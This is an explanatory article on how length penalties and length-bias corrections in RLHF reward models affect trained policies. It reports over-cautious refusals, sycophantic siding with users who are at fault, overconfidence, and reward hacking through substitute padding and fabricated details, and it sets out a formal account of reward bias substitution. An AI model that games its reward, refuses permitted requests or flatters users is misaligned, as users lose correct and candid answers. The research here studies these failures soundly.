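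The length penalty reversed much of the growth in answer length, but the score fell 1.9 points below its level before reinforcement learning. That difference could be chance. The score was also 3.7 points lower than without the penalty, which is harder to attribute to chance, though the researchers report only one run of each version. They suggest that the penalty stopped the model from completing tasks that needed many steps.

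The model shortened its reasoning far more than the penalty required. Reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens carried no penalty, yet the median length fell to about 4,000. The model can't predict exactly how long its reasoning will be, so reasoning less on every task may have been an easy way to stay under the threshold on hard ones. A higher threshold might have preserved more of the score.

Longer reasoning didn't guarantee a better score either. The version with half the weight on meeting every criterion reasoned the longest but scored no higher than the fine-tuned model. The penalised model probably lost particular steps that the tasks needed, and counting tokens can't identify those steps.

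### Refusals and agreement

A model can also shorten its answers by refusing. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained policies using PPO with a length penalty and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the starting policies. The penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined in the later stages. The researchers attribute the decline to habits that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution. Lamparth and colleagues describe the paper's examples as over-cautious refusals.

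A penalised policy could plausibly refuse more because the reward models for general conversation were trained on data that included judgements of harmlessness, and a refusal is usually both harmless and short. But Miao and colleagues also list excessive caution among the faults of RLHF in general. They illustrate this caution with examples and do not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty, so PPO may have produced the same caution without it.

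The mathematics experiment measured refusals by giving three models 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. Models trained with the penalty refused bluntly more often and explained their refusals less often, while the overall refusal rate changed little. An explanation may help someone with a legitimate reason to ask by showing them how to rephrase the request.

Agreeing with the user can also make an answer shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which people described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. After accounting for differences between models and prompts, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than answers that didn't (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

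Answers that tell users they behaved badly are longer than answers that take their side, which makes sense because such criticism usually calls for an explanation. The difference is roughly 30 tokens, so a policy could gain more than two points under the stronger penalty in the GRPO experiment by taking the user's side.

But the comparison is observational, so endorsing answers may be shorter for other reasons. The pattern also did not appear in every one of the eight models. When the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, that verdict was not reliably linked to the length of the original answer.

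The GRPO experiment measured a different form of sycophancy, whether a model abandons a correct answer when challenged rather than whether it approves of someone's conduct. The starting model already gave way 65% of the time, which also left limited room for an increase. A better test would give the penalised policies the Reddit conflicts and count how often they side with the person at fault.

Training can increase sycophancy whether it shortens answers or rewards long ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their answers from 877 characters to 734. They also cite Beigi and colleagues, who found that policies trained to exploit a preference for verbosity became more sycophantic. Correcting the preference for verbosity might therefore reduce sycophancy in one model, while a length penalty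 strong enough to remove explanations might increase it in another.

### Asking for brevity in a prompt

A developer can also get shorter answers by putting an instruction in the system prompt, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged and uses no reward model. Experiments with prompts can show what models leave out when asked to be brief, but not which habits a policy would learn from thousands of rewarded attempts.

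Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, compared the effects of neutral instructions and instructions to be concise on 17 models (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025, *Phare*). The neutral prompts told a model to answer the user's questions, while the concise ones added requests such as "Answer the question briefly". The researchers used several wordings of each so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusual phrase.

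Instructions to be concise made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Many of the questions came from satirical articles. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. A model told to be brief can just name a country, but a good answer has to say that the story is false.

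Because each model answered under both kinds of prompt, the instruction probably caused the difference. However, 20% is the largest drop, not the average, and three LLM judges marked the answers. Le Jeune and colleagues also left out models that reason before answering. Such a model could recognise the false premise while reasoning and then reject it in a few words.

The instructions also asked for brevity without making an exception for important warnings or corrections, even though these can be short. In the answer about tiles, "Never mix bleach with another cleaner" is six words, and "That story is satire" is four. An instruction to be brief but always correct a false premise might avoid much of the loss, though the researchers did not test one.

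On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added word limits to the system prompt of Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The limits were 25 words for text between uses of a tool, such as running a program or editing a file, and 100 words for final responses. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in quality. A broader investigation later found a 3% drop for two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

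Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the word limits may not account for the whole drop. One possible cause is that the text between tool uses helps the agent keep track of its plan, as well as informing the user, so limiting that text could also affect the code.

Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, four days after adding it. If Anthropic had trained the same limits into the model, it would have had to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version to remove them.

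## How removing one reward bias can shift a model toward another

When a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers, the model also became overconfident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where a correction reduces one bias while training moves the policy towards another unwanted trait, with no gain in quality. They argue that any correction aimed at a single trait can cause this, and that the tests developers usually run can't detect it.

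### Subtracting one trait from the reward

Their account starts with a list of measurable traits of an answer, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as its length, its stated confidence and its number of bullet points. A developer takes a fixed test set and finds the weights that best predict the reward model's scores from these traits:

$$\tilde r \approx g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \dots + g_K\phi_K$$

"Best" means the smallest average squared error, as in ordinary regression. If $\phi_1$ is length, then $g_1$ is the reward model's linear reliance on length, and the correction subtracts that part of the score:

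$$\tilde r' = \tilde r - g_1\phi_1$$

If the developer refits the weights on the same test set, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The correction passes this test by construction, regardless of how it later affects a policy. A fixed length penalty has the same form, except the developer chooses the weight instead of estimating it.

The account also separates relevant traits from spurious ones, which give no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the other traits are known. For example, opening an answer about mould with "Great question!" is probably a spurious trait.

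Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward changed, and whether the average of any spurious trait other than the targeted one changed.

| True reward | No other spurious trait shifts | Another spurious trait shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
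| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"No effect" is a misleading name when the aim is concision. Suppose a correction makes a policy give the 31-word answer about tiles instead of the 88-word one. If the true reward counts only correct instructions and warnings, the reward stays the same, and the correction is classed as "no effect" even though it saved the reader 57 words. The correction counts as a success only if the true reward includes the reader's time. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting how far the policy moved, which would at least show that something had changed.

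### The Gaussian case

Lamparth and colleagues show how each outcome can arise in an example with three traits: length, confidence and accuracy. Across the reference policy's answers, each trait follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with accuracy (this $\sigma$ is a number, not the logistic function), while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. The reward model gives a weight to each trait, but the true reward depends only on accuracy:

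$$\tilde r = a\,\phi_{\text{length}} + b\,\phi_{\text{confidence}} + w\,\phi_{\text{accuracy}}, \qquad r^* = w\,\phi_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Training shifts the average of any trait by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. This was an approximation for answers in general, but it is exact here. After training on the uncorrected reward, average confidence is therefore $(\rho a + b)/\beta$ and average accuracy is $(\sigma a + w)/\beta$. Removing the length term leaves $b/\beta$ and $w/\beta$. The correction has changed them by

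$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta r^* = -\frac{\sigma a w}{\beta}$$

Suppose that $a = b = w = 1$ and $\beta = 4$. Suppose also that longer answers are less confident ($\rho = -0.5$), perhaps because the model hedges when it is unsure, and slightly more accurate ($\sigma = 0.3$).

| | Before the correction | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 0.200 | −0.050 | −0.250 |
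| Average confidence | 0.125 | 0.250 | +0.125 |
| True reward | 0.325 | 0.250 | −0.075 |

Correcting the length bias shortens answers as intended, but confidence rises and the true reward falls, so this is a harmful substitution. The true reward falls because accurate answers tended to be longer, so the reward for length had also favoured accuracy.

The outcome depends on how length correlates with confidence and with accuracy. If length were unrelated to confidence and longer answers were less accurate, the same subtraction would make answers shorter and more accurate without changing how confident they are. If length were unrelated to both traits, it would only shorten the answers.

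The outcome can also depend on the test set used to estimate the weight on length. In a second example, Lamparth and colleagues add a term for squared length, so the reward model's score falls with length among very short answers and rises with length among longer ones. On test answers of ordinary length, the estimated weight is 1.0, so the correction subtracts a reward for length. On test answers that average 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimate is −1.4, so the correction adds a reward for length. With the same reward model and reference policy, the first correction lowers the true reward by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14.

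### What a fixed test set leaves out

Their main theorem is that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, correlation with length, and any combination of such scores, even if the true reward of every test answer is known.

The proof uses one reward model, one correction, one test set and four reference policies. The three traits are uncorrelated in the test set. The table gives the results for $\beta = 4$ with all weights equal to 1. Any small positive number would work in the proof in place of 0.3.

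| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 | +0.125 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.125 | −0.075 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | Overcorrection |

Every test score is identical in the four rows because the test answers, their scores and their true rewards are the same. The rows differ in which traits go together in each reference policy's answers, and the test set has no information about that. If a developer applied the same corrected reward model to two language models, the correction would help one that pads its long answers and harm one that uses the extra length to check its facts.

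In the second and third rows, confidence falls, although the reward model rewards it and the true reward doesn't depend on it. The definitions count any shift in a spurious trait, in either direction, so they include this fall even though most people would call it an improvement. The third row is closer to what people normally mean by overcorrection. The theorem doesn't depend on confidence falling, because changing 0.5 to −0.5 in those rows makes confidence rise instead and leaves the test scores identical.

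The proof requires a test set that differs from the reference policy's own answers. If the test answers come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each one by $e^{\tilde r'/\beta}$ to estimate the trained policy's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives, because the sample will contain few of them.

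The theorem proves that test scores can fail, not that they usually do, so they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-N and 0.61 with their performance in PPO. A developer can reasonably use such scores to discard bad reward models, but the scores are weak evidence that a particular correction has worked.

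A companion theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by also examining answers from the policies trained before and after the correction. The developer needs the true reward of those answers and a list of the spurious traits. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the averages of the true reward and the traits over each policy's answers. The theorem also applies to DPO because it doesn't depend on how the two policies were trained.

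In practice nobody has the true reward, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the measure used in its place. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who had used only the multiple-choice test would have missed the harm.

### A re-test with best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on real reward models. They compared the calibration by Huang and colleagues, which subtracts the overall trend of reward with length, with the activation projection by Fein and colleagues. Lamparth and Fein worked on both this paper and the projection paper, so they were comparing their own method with a competing one.

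Each of five reward models, with and without the corrections, selected the highest-scoring of a small model's 64 answers to each prompt. The prompts were general requests from AlpacaEval and 807 mathematics problems from GSM8K. Best-of-N takes fairly little compute to show which answers a corrected reward model scores highly, but always taking the top answer is a cruder form of optimisation than training with a KL penalty.

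On AlpacaEval, calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation between reward and length, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Projection lowered it to 0.035. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rate of each corrected reward model's choices against those of the uncorrected model.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Calibrated | Projected | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected |
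|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two. Projection raised it for four, but caused the largest drop in the table for AllenAI-Llama-8B, even though it removed nearly all of that model's remaining correlation with length. Calibration gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest correlation of all, yet that model's choices improved slightly. So we can't tell whether the answers got better even from the within-prompt correlation.

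On the mathematics problems, calibration raised the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.096, while projection cut it to 0.007. Average accuracy was 62.1% without a correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with projection. Projection's gain came entirely from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. Calibration reduced accuracy most for AllenAI-Llama-8B, by 3.6 points.

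These results are good evidence that a correction can pass a pooled test and still make a reward model's choices worse. The researchers didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other trait in the chosen answers, so the results aren't evidence that the correction replaced one bias with another. Overcorrection alone could explain the losses. The win rates are also close to 50%, and the researchers used the same calibration setting for every reward model, although Huang and colleagues allow its strength to vary.

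### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues searched 30 papers on corrections for reward models and preference training for the evidence their account requires, and found it in none of them.

In five of the papers, a correction lowered quality in at least one setting. For example, balancing the RLCD data by length produced a policy that won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Another twelve papers, including *ODIN* and the corrections by Zhao, Kim and Cai and their colleagues, reported better policies but didn't measure a full set of other traits. The remaining thirteen, including *SimPO*, didn't isolate the correction's effect on answer quality.

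The count of five failures should be read with some caution. The bad results for the papers by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues come from the best-of-64 re-test, while the original results were mostly favourable. For length-regularised DPO, the evidence is a fall in win rate from about 56% to 45% on summaries at one value of $\beta$. Park and colleagues called that difference statistically insignificant, and each setting had only one training run.

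The other 25 papers lack evidence of a clean success, but that doesn't mean they failed. Three of the twelve papers with better policies tracked some other behaviour. In one of them, Srivastava and colleagues measured how often the policy refused harmless requests and found that the rate was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher with the correction. Without that measurement, nobody would have known that this side effect existed or that it was small. None of the 30 papers measured how confident the trained policy's answers were, although confidence seems to be one of the traits a length correction is most likely to affect.

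### Whether the pressure is redirected

In the Gaussian case, removing the reward for length raises confidence because that reward had lowered it by favouring long answers that were also less confident. The reward model's weight on confidence stays at $b$ throughout, and after the correction confidence rises to the level that $b$ alone would produce. Lamparth and colleagues describe substitution as optimisation pressure moving from one trait to another, which doesn't happen in this case.

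When $b = 0$, the reward model has no preference about confidence. The correction raises average confidence from −0.125 to 0, the reference policy's level. This still counts as harmful substitution under the account, because a spurious trait moved and the true reward fell, but "correlated drift" would be a better description.

Some corrections do redirect pressure, though, for example when training rescales the reward. Removing the length term in the worked example reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.61 to 1.41. If training rescales the corrected scores to their old spread, every remaining weight grows by 14%. Confidence then rises by 0.160 instead of 0.125, and the extra 0.035 comes from added pressure on confidence. GRPO rescales this way by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores. In this example, the rescaling also strengthens the reward for accuracy,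 so the true reward falls by only 0.040.

Retraining a reward model on the same raters' choices without using length can change its weights on other features. Similarly, when LMSYS left length out of its regression on Arena votes, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because lists and length are correlated. In the worked example, ordinary regression without length would change the weight on confidence from 1 to $b + \rho a = 0.5$, and the weight on accuracy from 1 to $w + \sigma a = 1.3$.

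But the trained policy's average confidence is then $0.5/4 = 0.125$ and its true reward is $1.3/4 = 0.325$, the same as before the correction. The new weights cancel the drift, so answers get shorter without lowering the true reward. This works because the example assumes that the traits have the same correlations in the reward model's training data as in the reference policy's answers. Suppose instead that longer answers in the training data are more confident, with a correlation of 0.5, while the policy's longer answers are still less confident. Retraining then raises the weight on confidence to 1.5, and the policy's average confidence rises to 0.375. That increase of 0.25 is twice the drift from simple subtraction.

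Retraining is therefore risky mainly when the data come from models or people that write differently from the policy. There is some evidence of a similar shift in image classifiers. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

The GRPO experiment can't show which mechanism caused the shift. The penalty was fixed and the reward model was frozen, so changes in the reward model's weights weren't the cause, but GRPO's rescaling and the correlations in the policy's answers could both have contributed.

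### Earlier ideas about incomplete rewards

Older theory predicts more direct harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a true utility that depends on several attributes competing for limited resources, and a proxy that includes only some of those attributes. They prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the optimiser could raise the proxy further by taking resources from it.

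A length penalty can create this kind of competition because each added word lowers the reward. If the reward counts the instructions for cleaning tiles but not the warning about gas, including the warning only lowers the score. The result then predicts that the warning will disappear, whereas in the Gaussian case it could become more or less common, depending on the correlations. A KL penalty would normally keep the warning from disappearing entirely, since the reference policy often includes it.

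The two accounts also concern different traits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's missing attributes are things people want, such as warnings, while the other traits in Lamparth and colleagues' account are things people don't want rewarded for their own sake. A policy that drops both warnings and expressions of doubt to save words could have both problems.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a cycle in which developers penalise one kind of bad behaviour, a similar behaviour replaces it, and they add another penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that this happens because the forbidden behaviour probably earned a high reward, and very similar behaviour probably does too.

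According to the exact solution for the best policy under RLHF, if a developer makes one answer impossible and changes nothing else, the remaining answers keep the same proportions relative to each other. Suppose that a trained policy opens 60% of its answers with "Great question!", 30% with "What a good question!" and 10% with no compliment. If the developer makes only the first opener impossible, the best policy's use of the second rises from 30% to 75%. A developer who counted only "Great question!" would see it disappear and miss the increase in the other compliment.

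Banning particular phrases, or penalising a few types of filler in a rubric, can lead a model to switch to padding that the rules don't cover. A length penalty is less vulnerable to this because it lowers the reward for every long answer, including close variants of the ones that caused the complaint. Arbital's argument about unblocked strategies mainly concerns much more capable systems, for which one such strategy could be disastrous. In current chat models, the replacement is usually another kind of padding, and the developer can see it and try again.

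### Who decides which traits are spurious

The label "substitution" depends on which traits someone classes as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues treat stated confidence as spurious in the GRPO experiment. But before the penalty, the model's confidence was a useful though imperfect guide to its accuracy, so confidence may be a relevant trait under a strict reading of their definition. The result would then count as overcorrection, though the model is less trustworthy under either label.

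The same problem applies to length, which often reflects useful detail and so would usually count as relevant under the definition. Lamparth and colleagues answer that a developer who sets out to remove a trait's influence has already declared it spurious. That is true, but the developer may be wrong, and the framework would reveal the mistake only if the measure of true reward did.

People also disagree about what makes an answer good. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same answers about mental health. Their agreement was low, between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews showed that some of the differences came from incompatible clinical approaches. One psychiatrist might see a reassuring sentence as padding while another sees it as part of the treatment, and measuring the policy's answers can't settle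 which view is right.

A reward model can also favor traits that nobody thought to measure. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched automatically for odd preferences in Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model from the GRPO experiment. Of 17 candidate traits, the reward model favored 10 that a strong LLM judge disliked. These included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words. A developer would probably think to check for invented details but not for triple spaces. A policy doesn't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model, but an automated search like this could find more traits to check.

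Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit. They say that a correction can at best show no substitution among the traits that someone measured.

### Checks on a correction

Most of their recommended checks need only a corrected reward model and a modest amount of computation:

- Run best-of-N or a short training run with the original and corrected rewards, and compare the quality of the resulting answers. The judge of quality shouldn't use the same criteria as the reward.
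- Measure traits the correction didn't target in those same answers. For a length correction, the minimum is confidence and sycophancy as well as length.
- Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after, since it affects training but not ranking accuracy.
- Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families, since the theorem's four outcomes differ only in the reference policy.
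- Estimate the correction on at least two kinds of test data, such as human and LLM judgements, and see whether the outcome changes.

They also suggest applying only part of the correction if quality falls. With the tile answers scored earlier, halving the penalty from 0.02 to 0.01 points per word let the answer with the warning score highest, so the only problem was that the correction was too strong. In the Gaussian case, half the correction loses half as much true reward as the full correction, and no partial correction does better than leaving the length bias alone. A developer who saw that pattern would need a correction that can distinguish useful length from padding.

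The direction of each shift matters as well as its size. A fall in confidence might improve an overconfident policy, but it would worsen one that already hedged too much. Average confidence can also hide harm, because it may not change if a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones. A developer should therefore compare confidence with accuracy on each kind of question.
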